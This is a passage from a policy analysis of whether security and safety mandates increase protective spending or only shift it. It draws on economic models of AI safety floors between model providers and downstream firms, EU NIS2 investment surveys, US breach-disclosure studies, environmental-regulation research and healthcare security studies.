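Even if companies spend too little, requiring them to spend more may not help. In the model, every dollar buys some protection, but if a rule raised the company's budget to $3.47 million and $2.24 million of that went on reports that stop no attacks, the breach probability would still be 22%. Rules that demand the same protection everywhere can also waste money, because some assets are already safe and protecting others costs more than it's worth.

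A legislator would also struggle to find the right amount of spending to require. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the likelihood of an attack or of its success, and that very large losses are hard to value. In economic models of supply chains, a requirement on one company can also change how much another spends. In the example, a requirement of $1 million would do nothing, because the company already spends more. A requirement of $10 million would make a breach much less likely, but the total cost would be higher than with no rule.

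The legislator has a wide margin for error. Any spending requirement between $1.24 million and about $7.9 million would leave society better off than no rule, provided the money buys real protection.

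## The case that the effect depends on whom a rule binds and how strictly

An AI product usually passes through several companies before it reaches a customer, and a rule for one of them can change how much the others do to make it safe. A requirement could therefore make the product safer or less safe, depending on which company has to meet it and how strict it is.

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, advises that rules are likely to work better the more precisely they target the company best placed to prevent a harm. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer of Cornell Tech argues that debates about the single best-placed company "miss the point". Laufer imagines a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers might then check less, knowing that every restaurant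 will check again.

Two economic models examine when this would happen in AI. They reach different answers, and neither uses data from real companies.

### A game between two companies

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game between a model provider and a downstream firm, which might adapt the provider's language model to summarise doctors' notes. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the two companies choose. The game has five steps:

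1. A regulator announces any safety floors.
2. The two companies agree on how to share the revenue.
3. The provider invests in safety and brings the technology to a level x.
4. The downstream firm sees x and raises the finished product to a level y, which can't be lower than x.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies divide it as agreed.

Either company can also give up, in which case both earn nothing. Otherwise their profits are:

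provider's profit = δ × r × y − c₀ × x²

downstream firm's profit = (1 − δ) × r × y − c₁ × (y − x)²

The provider's share of the revenue is δ, and each unit of safety brings in revenue r. Costs are quadratic, with coefficients c₀ and c₁, so each further unit of safety costs more than the one before. Each company pays only for its own contribution but earns a share of the revenue from both.

The regulator can set a floor on x, on y or on both. The provider's contribution counts towards a floor on y, but that floor binds the downstream firm, which moves last and has to make up any shortfall.

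Without a floor, the downstream firm adds (1 − δ)r/(2c₁) to whatever the provider has done. The provider can predict this and invests δr/(2c₀).

### How a weak floor can lower safety

Suppose r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, each contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625 in costs, for a profit of 0.1875.

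Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product is already at 0.50, but the floor changes what happens if the provider invests nothing. The downstream firm would previously have stopped at 0.25, but now it must reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. It stays, because its revenue of 0.245 just covers its cost of 0.240. The provider also receives 0.245 and has no costs, so it earns more than before. It therefore invests nothing, and safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

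Any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect. With a lower floor, the provider's half of the revenue is worth less than the 0.1875 it earns by investing, so it invests as before. With a floor above 0.5, the downstream firm can't cover its costs alone, so the provider has to contribute. Floors just above 0.375 are the worst, reducing safety by almost a quarter.

| Floor | Provider's contribution | Downstream firm's contribution | Safety of product | Provider's profit | Downstream firm's profit |
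|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on product | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 on product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 on product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 on provider | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 on provider, 0.45 on product | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 on provider, 1 on product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

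Laufer and colleagues call this "backfiring" and prove that it doesn't depend on these particular numbers. With squared costs and any split that gives both companies some revenue, at least one floor on the downstream firm alone makes the product less safe than no rule would. The proof considers a floor just below the level the companies would reach anyway. If the provider lets safety fall to that floor, it loses almost no revenue but saves a substantial cost, because the downstream firm has been making a profit and will do extra work rather than leave. Some weak floors don't backfire, and in the example a floor of 0.3 changes nothing.

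Safety falls further when the provider takes more of the revenue. If it takes 10%, only floors above 0.475 reduce safety, and by at most 5%. If it takes 90%, safety can fall by about 42%. The most exposed downstream firms would therefore be those that depend on a powerful provider.

The size of the loss also depends on whether the companies can renegotiate. In the paper's example, they choose the split after the regulator announces the floor of 0.49, to maximise their joint profit. The provider's share rises to about 88% and it invests 0.245, almost as much as before, but the product still only reaches 0.49. With this kind of bargaining, floors below about 0.44 no longer backfire, which limits the loss to about 12%.

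A regulator could easily set a weak floor by accident. It can't observe how safe products would be without the rule, and industry lobbyists may press it to write current practice into law. In the example, a floor at the current level of 0.5 leaves the product as safe as before, but the provider stops contributing and the downstream firm's profit falls to zero.

### When floors help both companies

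The last row of the table has a floor of 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the product. Each company contributes 0.5 and earns 0.25, a third more than without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. No other pair of contributions would give the two companies a higher joint profit.

The two companies can't reach this result just by promising to. If the provider voluntarily invested 0.5, the downstream firm would do best to stop at 0.75, where it earns 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That would leave the provider with 0.125, less than it earns by investing only 0.25. The provider expects this, so it invests less. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a "commitment device", since each company can invest more once it knows the other has to do the same.

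Under their second theorem, both companies earn more than they would without a rule if the regulator sets the provider's floor slightly above its voluntary level and raises the product's floor by twice as much. This holds for any revenue split that gives both companies a share.

Rules that bind both companies can still reduce safety if the floors are too low. With floors of 0.1 on the provider and 0.45 on the product, the provider cuts its contribution to 0.1 and safety falls to 0.45. A strict floor on the downstream firm alone can work. A floor of 1 on the product makes it as safe as the stricter pair of floors does, but leaves the downstream firm with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. A floor on the provider alone never lowers safety in this model, because the downstream firm adds its usual 0.25 to whatever it receives.

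In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. They solved one example for more than 100,000 combinations of floors and again found some that backfire and some that help both companies. They also proved that, if costs are again quadratic, floors can backfire whenever both companies would voluntarily invest in both performance and safety.

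If customers pay only for performance, providers invest nothing in safety voluntarily, so a minimum standard can't reduce that investment. The risk of backfiring is therefore greater for protections that customers value, such as keeping a medical assistant from leaking patient records, than where the harm falls on outsiders, as with most misuse. Providers may still do some work to prevent harm to outsiders because it protects their reputations, and a rule could displace that work.

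### What changes when downstream firms compete

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different result for a provider that serves several competing firms. Its example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves them money, but it might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

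The provider invests first. Each firm then bargains with it over a fee, decides how much safety data to collect itself, and chooses how much to sell. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the firm collects. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the provider's contribution, because the provider's general data are less relevant to the firm's task. The avoidable cost of accidents is b, β measures how quickly that cost falls as data accumulate, and a is the cost that remains even with a perfectly trained model. Gordon and Loeb used a function of the same form for the chance of a security breach.

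The firm keeps collecting data until another example costs as much as it saves. This gives it a target for the total, which Tsoy calls k_m, and it collects only what the provider hasn't supplied:

k = k_m − n^ρ, or zero if the provider has already reached the target

Downstream firms therefore cut their own investment when the provider does more. Suppose the target is 100 and the provider's data are worth 30 to each firm, so each firm collects the other 70. If a rule makes the provider raise its contribution to 60, each firm cuts its own to 40 and the total stays at 100. The rule has moved work from the firms to the provider without making the product safer. Safety improves only if the provider must contribute more than 100, in which case the firms collect nothing themselves.

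Tsoy summarises these results as showing that minimum safety levels lead to higher investment, but the formulas support this only for floors that are high enough. A lower floor on the provider can leave the total unchanged, as in the example. A floor on the finished products has no effect if it is below the firms' target. If it is above the target, it can raise the total, and the provider invests at least as much as before. No floor lowers the total as long as the companies stay in the market.

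Moving work to the provider can still save money, because all the firms benefit from the provider's work. Suppose ρ is 0.5, so that the provider needs 900 examples to make a contribution worth 30 and 3,600 to make one worth 60. Moving from the smaller contribution to the larger one requires the provider to collect 2,700 more examples and saves each firm 30. If an example costs the provider and the firms the same amount, the move saves money once more than 90 firms use the model.

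Competition encourages each firm to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because a firm with fewer accidents can take sales from its rivals. But more rivals also mean lower sales for each firm, which lowers the safety target. The provider may invest too little because it can't collect the full value of its work through fees.

### Why the models disagree

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's stylised quadratic costs and its lack of an explicit account of competition and bargaining. Competition seems to matter less than the other differences. In Tsoy's main approximation, a firm's investment in safety doesn't depend on how much its rivals invest.

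The downstream firm's response when the provider cuts back matters more. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the firm adds a fixed amount, so the product gets worse by the full size of the cut until it reaches the regulatory floor. The provider can use that floor to make the firm do more than it would choose to. In Tsoy's model, firms have a target for the total and make up the difference voluntarily, so a floor below that target gives the provider no additional help.

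The two models also differ in when the companies settle the price. In the one that produces backfiring, they agree on a revenue split before the provider invests, so the provider keeps its full share even if it then does nothing. In Tsoy's model, they bargain over the fee after the provider invests. A provider that has done little leaves each firm with more work, so the firm will pay a lower fee. This is why a floor above the firms' target doesn't lead the provider to cut back.

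Actual contracts may fit neither model well. A large bank might negotiate its fee after testing an AI model, as Tsoy assumes, while a small software company probably pays the list price. If the provider then neglects safety, the small company can't bargain the price down, and rebuilding its product around another AI model might be expensive. Backfiring seems more plausible for small companies than for large banks.

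### What strict rules do to profits and entry

A rule strict enough to raise safety may also drive companies out of the market. In the example with an even revenue split, the companies can't reach a safety level above 2 without one of them losing money, so they don't offer the product if the regulator sets a higher floor. Tsoy likewise finds that a very strict floor on firms' products may lead them to stop using AI, and that a very strict floor on the provider may force it to leave the market.

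Tsoy finds that a moderate floor on the provider, by contrast, raises the industry's joint profits as long as the downstream firms still do some safety work of their own. The provider earns less, but the downstream firms together save more than it loses. Total safety stays at the downstream firms' target, so the benefit is purely financial. Both models therefore support moderate requirements on providers, but such a requirement always makes the product safer only in the model by Laufer and colleagues.

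Tsoy also considers who should pay for accidents. If the law moves part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover the cost, so investment in safety and everyone's profits stay the same. This result depends on companies being able to bargain freely and pay whatever they owe. If the law adds new liability, the companies invest more when they can prevent most of the accidents, but may invest less when they can't, because their profits fall.

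Regulators could use fines or subsidies instead of a floor. Higher fines for accidents encourage investment but reduce profits, while subsidies for safety work increase both at the public's expense.

Strict rules might also drive firms towards open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In Tsoy's model, the option to switch lowers the provider's fees but doesn't change investment. Firms that actually switch lose the benefit of the provider's safety work, and total safety can fall. Tsoy doesn't work out whether regulation would cause firms to switch, but if it did, a strict rule could reduce safety even though the provider complied with it.

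### How far the models apply to AI security

Both models treat safety as a single number to which each company contributes. AI security is harder to divide up, because a downstream firm can't encrypt the provider's copy of the model weights and the provider can't restrict a bank's internal accounts. The article in Fast Company Middle East acknowledges that a medical software company can't easily find weaknesses it has inherited from the underlying model. If the provider stops looking for them, more work by the software company may not make up for it.

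An attacker who looks for the weakest point makes this problem worse. In the example with a floor of 0.49, total safety falls by only 2%, but the provider's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero. If an attacker can succeed by exploiting the provider's part alone, the product may have become far less secure. Both models treat accidents as happening at a rate that depends on investment, and neither includes an attacker, such as a thief or a hostile government, who can adapt to the companies' choices.

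Displacement in the other direction also looks more dangerous if the two companies' work isn't interchangeable. In Tsoy's model, firms that cut their own effort know exactly how much protection the provider has supplied, so the total doesn't fall. A real firm that skips its own tests may be wrong about what the provider has covered, and that mistake, rather than the decision to save money, would weaken security.

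The two models also assume perfect enforcement, and the backfiring result can change if the downstream firm is able to cheat. With a floor of 0.49 and no help from the provider, the firm earns 0.005 if it complies. If it could ignore the floor and stop at 0.25, it would earn 0.0625. A provider that expected the firm to cheat would keep investing, and safety would stay at 0.50, but if the provider wrongly trusted the firm to comply, safety would fall to 0.25. Neither model includes compliance paperwork, so they can't show whether compliance takes time away from security work within a company.

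Tsoy sets aside catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that more training data can reduce. But preventing catastrophic harm is much of the reason for regulating frontier developers. Most of that harm would fall on people outside the industry, so a floor might be worthwhile even if it reduced the industry's profits.

Both main analyses also include only one provider, so they leave out the race between frontier developers. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers and finds that competition lowers their fees without changing investment in safety, but those providers don't race to release a model first. A working paper described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy does address such a race. Dziuda, a co-author, suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support that lets them pursue safety as well as new capabilities.

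The EU Code's security chapter and the California and New York laws all place their main duties on providers, so the backfiring theorem does not predict their effects. The more relevant possibility for these rules is that downstream firms do less as the provider does more, as in Tsoy's model. To test this, researchers would need to measure security work at both providers and downstream firms before and after a rule takes effect. A study of providers alone could find an increase in effort and miss an equal fall among downstream firms.

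## Does spending grow when rules arrive, or only shift?

Critics and supporters of regulation disagree about whether companies increase their security budgets when they face a new rule. AI developers rarely publish these budgets, so the best evidence comes from industries that have been subject to security or environmental rules for longer.

### Security budgets under European law

The EU's NIS2 Directive sets cybersecurity duties for organisations such as banks, hospitals, power companies and water utilities. In October 2024 it replaced an earlier directive that covered fewer sectors. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, surveys these organisations each year about the previous year's budget. *NIS Investments 2024* (Drougkas, Komzaite and colleagues, 2024) reports phone interviews with 1,350 organisations, 50 from each member state. *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and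 Skritaite, 2025) reports another 1,080 interviews, held between May and August 2025.

| Budget year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median IT spending | €10 million | €15 million | €20 million |
| Median security spending | €0.7 million | €1.4 million | €1.5 million |
| Security as a share of IT spending (median) | 7.1% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Security staff as a share of IT staff (median) | 11.9% | 11.1% | 10.6% |

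Security spending doubled in 2023, the year after the EU adopted NIS2 and the year before its duties were due to apply. This is consistent with companies preparing early, but some of the increase may reflect a change in ENISA's sample. The 2024 survey added sectors that the old directive had not covered, including waste water, space and IT service companies, and organisations in the new sectors spent a larger share of their IT budgets on security than those in the old ones.

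For example, if 80 organisations each spend 8% of their IT budget on security and a survey then adds 20 that spend 12%, the average rises to 8.8% even though no organisation has increased its spending. Drougkas and colleagues acknowledge that the new sectors could help explain the higher share. The reported median budget also fell from €2 million for 2020 to €0.6 million for 2021, which is hard to believe as a real change in what European companies spent.

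Drougkas and colleagues also reproduce figures from the consultancy Gartner, which put security at 5.6% of IT spending in the EU in 2023, far below the 9.6% average in their own survey. Gartner's figures show the EU's share rising by half a percentage point that year. North America's rose by 0.3 points to 6.7%, and the share in Asia and the Pacific fell slightly to 6.1%. European spending may therefore have grown a little faster than elsewhere, but these regions differ in much more than their cybersecurity laws.

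Companies outside the EU were planning to spend more too. In a Gartner survey of 2,457 technology executives from various regions, 80% expected to increase their security budgets in 2024. More attacks and the move to cloud computing would have pushed European budgets up even without NIS2.

### Compliance as a reason to spend

When ENISA asked organisations in 2025 what had driven their security investment, 70% named regulatory compliance and 42% named the next most common answer. Philippou and colleagues call compliance the main driver. Each organisation could choose up to three answers, according to the companion document by Philippou and colleagues, so 70% put compliance among their top three reasons. This doesn't mean that 70% of organisations would have invested nothing without the law, or that 70% of the spending depended on it.

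Organisations also reported gains beyond compliance. When asked to choose up to three things their investment had achieved, 45% named a better compliance record, 41% better risk management, 35% faster or more accurate incident detection and 26% better response and recovery. If compliance spending bought only paperwork, the last three figures should be much lower. But these are managers' own judgements about money they had chosen to spend, and ENISA didn't check them against any measure of performance.

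But median security spending rose only from €1.4 million to €1.5 million that year, and its share of IT spending didn't change. Since most companies say that regulation drives their spending, such a small rise is roughly what we would expect if compliance work were displacing other security work. We would also expect it if companies had paid for most of their preparations in 2023 and were now maintaining them. The survey doesn't separate spending on work the law requires from other security spending, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

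In their European survey, Drougkas and colleagues found that organisations spent mainly on baseline capabilities and paid much less attention to newer problems. Only 4% had invested in post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), and 68% said they would not invest in it. This resembles the American banks that put off similar preparations until they had dealt with their examiners' findings. But the survey doesn't show that NIS2 caused the neglect, and many of the smaller organisations might never have thought about quantum computers.

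Philippou and colleagues see signs that compliance becomes less dominant with time. For the coming year, 47% of organisations aimed to upgrade their security tools, and no more than 28% named compliance among their main goals. In banking, which has had strict security rules for longer than most sectors, compliance was already about as common a driver as several others. The researchers attribute this to regulation setting a baseline that companies then absorb into their ordinary work. But banks also lose money directly from break-ins, so they may always have had more reasons to spend.

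### More money but few more people

Extra money relieves a security team only if it pays for more hours of specialists' work. In the 2024 survey, 89% of organisations said they would need more security staff to comply with NIS2. They most often wanted skills in security engineering and daily operations, such as watching for attacks. Companies need these skills to protect their systems, which counts against the idea that the law mainly creates work for people who write reports.

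They are also the skills companies find hardest to hire. The EU was short of an estimated 299,000 cybersecurity specialists in 2024, 9% more than the year before. About a third of organisations in the 2024 survey had difficulty hiring in every area of security, and among small and medium-sized ones the figure was 59%. A year later, only a third of organisations planned to hire more security staff. Another 38% expected to keep the same number, and 24% planned to retrain existing staff.

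Security staff have made up a smaller share of IT staff every year since 2020, mostly because IT departments grew faster than security teams. The median security team grew from five people to six in the latest survey, so the falling share does not necessarily mean that security work was displaced. But a bigger IT department usually has more systems to protect, so each member of the security team may still have more to do.

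Philippou and colleagues infer that companies are spending on technology and outside services instead of their own teams. That is plausible, since spending has grown while staff shares have fallen, but the survey didn't cover how organisations divided their budgets. Higher salaries for scarce specialists could also raise spending without adding anyone to the team.

A move to technology can make up for a lack of staff. Software that installs routine patches, for example, frees an engineer to investigate a suspicious login. But the move can also leave the same few people with more tools to run. Among the organisations surveyed in 2025, 28% said they struggled to keep security staff because of excessive workload and burnout, the most common reason given.

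Outsourcing moves the work to companies that may not do it any better. In the 2025 survey, 43% of IT service companies, many of which run systems for other organisations, had not tested their own security in the past year. A hospital that hires such a company to meet its legal duties might report higher security spending and end up with a new weakness. Similarly, an AI developer might hand its server maintenance to a contractor so that its own engineers can answer a regulator's questions.

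### Organisations that can't get extra money

New duties are most likely to displace other security work where no new money comes with them. In the 2024 survey, Drougkas and colleagues asked organisations how they would pay for NIS2:

| Budget plan for NIS2 | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| No additional budget needed | 38% |
| Permanent increase expected | 34% |
| One-off increase expected | 14% |
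| Unable to ask for the additional budget | 14% |

The two kinds of increase add up to 48% of organisations, although the survey's summary states that "most" expected an increase. Excluding the organisations that needed nothing, more than three-quarters of the remaining 62% expected to get additional money.

Small and medium-sized organisations were in a worse position. All of them said they needed to invest more to comply, and 34% would be unable to secure the money. They also had fewer staff to spare. In the earlier example of a security team with 100 hours, the row with no new hours looks realistic for these organisations, but probably not for a large company that expects a permanent increase.

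Most frontier AI developers, like the large companies, can afford a compliance team, so a lack of specialists matters more for them than a lack of money. The financial pressure on small organisations is more relevant to downstream firms, if legislators extend security duties to them.

These answers were also forecasts, and an organisation that expected a permanent increase in 2024 may not have received it. The 2025 survey covered a different set of organisations. The median budget barely changed, which suggests that at least some of the expected increases were small or came later.

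### Patching is still slow

If larger budgets were paying for more security work, routine tasks should get done sooner. Patching is a useful test because it is well defined and delays are easy to measure. In ENISA's 2022 survey, 56% of organisations needed more than a month to patch. In 2025, about six in ten needed a month or longer to fix critical flaws in their critical systems, and 28% needed more than three months, rising to 51% among small and medium-sized organisations.

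The median security budget more than doubled between those two surveys, but patching didn't get faster. This doesn't prove that the money went on paperwork, because the later survey included new sectors and some of the delay has little to do with staff. A hospital can't easily switch off a scanner to update it, and a power company may depend on equipment whose manufacturer no longer supplies patches. When asked for their main obstacle to meeting NIS2, 27% of organisations named old systems and similar constraints, 23% the complexity of rules across countries, and 20% a lack of skilled staff.

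The second answer gives some support to critics of overlapping rules. Nearly a quarter of organisations thought differences between national requirements were a bigger obstacle than money or skills.

Half of the organisations named patching as one of the hardest NIS2 requirements. Philippou and colleagues treat this as a sign that the directive is "raising the bar" by making companies concentrate on demanding but essential work. The response does suggest that the law has drawn attention to patching, but an organisation can find a requirement difficult without meeting it, and the patching times show no sign of progress so far.

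Slow patching is becoming more dangerous. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that attackers can sometimes exploit a newly published flaw within hours, and that AI is making flaws easier to find. It contrasts the patching delays with the EU's 2026 score of 71.53 out of 100 on ENISA's index of national cybersecurity. The index measures countries' policies and practices, so a country can score well while its hospitals take months to patch. ENISA's November 2026 assessment repeats the 2025 survey's figures for IT service companies, 45% of which took more than three months to patch, so it can't show whether they have improved since.

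### What the surveys can't show

ENISA chose its sample to include organisations that the EU regulated or was about to regulate. It therefore has no comparison group of similar organisations that the rules will never cover, so it can't separate the effect of NIS2 on spending from the effects of ransomware, customers' demands or a general increase in IT budgets. Participation was voluntary, and ENISA gave priority to large organisations, which probably made the typical respondent better resourced than the typical organisation the law covers.

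The 2024 survey comes closest to a comparison because it included both sectors covered by the old directive and sectors waiting for NIS2 to take effect. The sectors that already had rules rated themselves higher on a ten-point scale for managing cyber risk (6.8 against 6.2), protecting their networks (7.0 against 6.3), and detecting and responding to attacks (7.1 against 6.3). They were also more likely to have a supplier security policy (80% against 62%). ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* presents such differences as evidence of the old directive's "positive impact".

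That conclusion goes too far. The EU regulated banks and energy companies first because an attack on them would do the most damage, and for the same reason they would probably have had better security than a waste-water company even without a directive. The scores are also self-assessments, and a company that has just been through an audit may overrate its maturity. The sectors without rules, however, spent a larger share of their IT budgets on security. This may be partly because some of them have small IT budgets, and basic protection has a minimum cost that takes up more of a small budget.

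A better comparison would follow both groups over time. If security spending grew faster after NIS2 took effect in the newly covered sectors than in those that already had rules, that would be some evidence that the law raised it. ENISA designed the 2024 survey partly as a baseline for this comparison. But NIS2 also made the rules stricter for the old sectors, so the comparison would probably understate the law's effect. Researchers could also compare member states that put the directive into national law earlier with those that did so later.

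The UK government has reviewed its own version of the original directive twice and run into the same problem. The *Second Post Implementation Review of the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* invited, but did not require, all 605 organisations under the rules to respond. The transport sector's response rate of 26% was above average. The review asked respondents what they had improved because of the regulations and compared their answers with those from an earlier survey. It did not try to estimate how many attacks the rules had prevented, on the grounds that "a counterfactual is impossible to prove".

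The government had no earlier incident figures because companies had no duty to report incidents to a central body before the regulations. Reported incidents can also fall because companies detect fewer of them. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the review nevertheless found that the regulations had largely succeeded in improving protection. That finding rests mostly on the views of regulated companies and their regulators, who both had reasons to judge their own work favourably.

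### Studies with a comparison group

American breach-disclosure laws offer much better evidence on causation. In 2002, California became the first state to require companies to tell customers when someone had gained access to their personal data. The other states followed over the next 16 years, so researchers could compare companies that already had the duty with companies that didn't.

*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) examined the web servers of 213,810 US companies. A server usually reports which version of its software it is running, and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, had saved these records for years. Murciano-Goroff matched each version to its release date to work out how old a company's software was and whether it had missed security updates. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a break-in,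 so software age is a reasonable, but partial, sign of how carefully a company looked after its systems.

The study compared the change in California with the change elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose software became two months newer in California and one and a half months newer in other states. The estimated effect of the law would be the extra half month, since the rest of the change happened nationwide. This works only if, without the law, software at California's companies would have changed as much as it did elsewhere. Murciano-Goroff checked this with financial companies, which already had a similar duty under federal law and so should not have reacted to the new one.

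The law made server software in California between 1.8% and 2.8% newer. In one of the study's estimates, the average improvement was about ten days. Among companies with the most popular websites, it was about a month. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest. The true effect may have been larger, because the law also protected Californian customers of companies based in other states. Some companies in the comparison group therefore had to comply too, which would reduce the measured difference between the groups.

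Two studies of investment found effects in the same direction after more states passed such laws. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that companies became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment. Investors also began to treat the companies as less risky, but this change was smaller where managers had already acted to reduce cyber risk. The smaller change at those companies fits the earlier point about baselines.

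*Mandatory Data Breach Disclosure and Insider Trading* found that companies invested more if their state had a stricter version of the law or if they faced a higher risk of a breach. At companies that didn't invest more, the risk of a breach rose, and insiders made larger profits from selling shares. Some managers apparently sold shares because they expected bad news, instead of doing more to protect customers' data.

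These results count against a strong version of the displacement argument, in which any new security duty leaves companies with less to spend on protection. They are also better evidence than the claims of American companies that overlapping rules had reduced their net security spending, because those companies offered no comparison. But none of the three studies shows whether the extra effort displaced other security work. A team that updated its web server ten days sooner might have postponed a check on its internal network, and no outsider could have observed the delay. More investment also does not necessarily mean fewer breaches, and *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease.

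Breach-disclosure laws also create unusually little compliance work. A company that never has a breach has nothing to disclose, so improving security is the cheapest way to comply. An AI law that requires a report on every new model creates work however secure the model is. The incident-reporting duties in the AI laws are more like breach-disclosure laws, but they require reports to a government office, which a developer may fear less than writing to millions of customers.

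### Environmental rules and research spending

Economists have measured crowding out more directly in environmental regulation. They ask whether a company that must reduce its pollution spends less on research or productive equipment than it otherwise would. The answer depends on whether they look at total spending or how it is divided. Suppose a company spends €100 million a year on research, including €10 million on cleaner technology, and a new rule makes it double the €10 million. If total spending rises to €110 million, the rule has displaced no other research. If the total stays at €100 million, spending on other research has fallen by €10 million. If the total rises to €105 million, a study of total spending would show an increase even though spending on other research had fallen by €5 million.

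Jaffe and Palmer (1997), in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, studied total research spending in US manufacturing industries. When an industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending was later about 1.5% higher. But the industries did not clearly produce more patents. The extra research may have gone into meeting the rules in ways that companies couldn't or didn't patent, or it may have achieved little. Total spending can't show which kinds of research grew.

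Kneller and Manderson (2012) studied the mix of spending from 2000 to 2006 in *Environmental Regulations and Innovation Activity in UK Manufacturing Industries*. Pressure to reduce pollution led industries to do more environmental research, but total research spending did not rise, most likely because environmental research displaced other research. They found no evidence that spending on environmental equipment displaced spending on other equipment.

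In *Environmental Regulation, Investment Timing, and Technology Choice*, Gray and Shadbegian (1998) found that American paper mills that invested heavily in pollution control spent less on productive equipment. The reduction was nearly as large as the extra spending on pollution control. Mills also tended to make both kinds of investment in the same years, probably because stopping production for building work is expensive. A company's response in a single year can therefore look very different from its response over a decade.

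Evidence from German companies suggests that limited funding is part of the explanation. Hottenrott and Rexhäuser (2015), in *Policy-Induced Environmental Technology and Inventive Efforts*, found that companies that introduced environmental technology because of regulation spent less on their own research. The effect was concentrated among companies that probably had trouble raising money. Neither the number of research projects nor the results of innovation fell, so the companies may have cut their least productive spending first or made their projects cheaper. A review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, concluded that environmental rules encourage cleaner technology, but that the benefits to the regulated companies don't seem large enough to cover their costs.

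Several of these studies found displacement, but the work the rules were meant to encourage grew, mostly at the expense of ordinary commercial research and investment. The studies therefore give little support to the view that AI rules weaken security. The closest parallel in AI would be a security rule that made a developer hire more security engineers and spend less on improving its models' capabilities. Supporters of regulation would count that as a success, and some would say it was the purpose of the rule.

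The parallel supports the critics only if an AI law mainly rewards reports and the team that writes them also does the unmeasured security work. In that case, reporting corresponds to environmental research in the British study, and the rest of security corresponds to the research that lost funding. The German results suggest that a company able to raise money easily is less likely to cut other work, so there is less reason to worry about the largest developers than about small ones.

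### Public money for research and for enforcement

Governments could also displace security research in their own budgets. The UK has put the most visible effort into technical work. In 2023 it gave £100 million in initial funding to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which tests models and researches safeguards. The US equivalent, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, started with much less. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024.

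Neither country had a binding national law on frontier AI, yet Britain's funding for technical work was roughly ten times the other's, though it was meant to last longer than a year. Evidently, the absence of regulation doesn't ensure that a government pays for research. Differences in national politics, or in how much a government trusts its companies to do the work, could easily outweigh any effect of regulation.

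The EU has a binding law, but the 36 staff of its model evaluation unit are hard to compare with the British and American budgets. Evaluating models for a regulator takes many of the same skills as evaluating them for a research institute, and some of what the regulator's staff learn may be just as useful for security. The EU also pays for research through programmes outside the AI Office, so a small office doesn't necessarily mean a small research budget.

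Even complete, current budgets would not show whether governments that regulate AI more fund less security research. There are too few governments to compare, they began at different times, and they don't all separate security research from other AI work the same way. The British and American sums also predate the EU's enforcement powers, so they can't show how a government's research spending changes once it has a law to enforce. New York announced money for AI research while preparing to regulate, and it would be a useful case if it published how much of that money went to security and how much it spent on enforcing the RAISE Act.

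## Does security bought under a mandate protect as well?

A company that buys security tools only because a rule requires them may install them carelessly or choose the cheapest ones that satisfy an inspector. It would then spend more on security without making its data much safer. American hospitals provide the best data on this. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires them to protect patients' records but largely lets each hospital choose the technology. An industry association asks hospitals every year which security tools they use, and public databases list many of their breaches.

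Few of these breaches resemble the theft of an AI model. *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) reports that hackers caused only 2% of publicised medical breaches between 2005 and 2008. Most of the rest involved lost or stolen equipment such as laptops, and a fifth involved fraud. The hospital studies are therefore better evidence of how organisations respond to rules than of whether a particular tool would stop a skilled attacker.

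### Investing before a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied 2,386 healthcare organisations from 2005 to 2009. It separated proactive investment, made before an organisation has had a breach, from reactive investment, made in response to one. It used a Cox proportional hazards model to estimate how much each factor raises or lowers the rate at which organisations suffer a security failure.

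In one study, organisations that invested in security proactively had fewer failures, and their breaches were smaller and cost less to report. Reactive investment had no clear effect. Proactive investment helped less when legal pressure prompted it. Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, a course summary of the study, suggests that organisations under a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing the threats they face.

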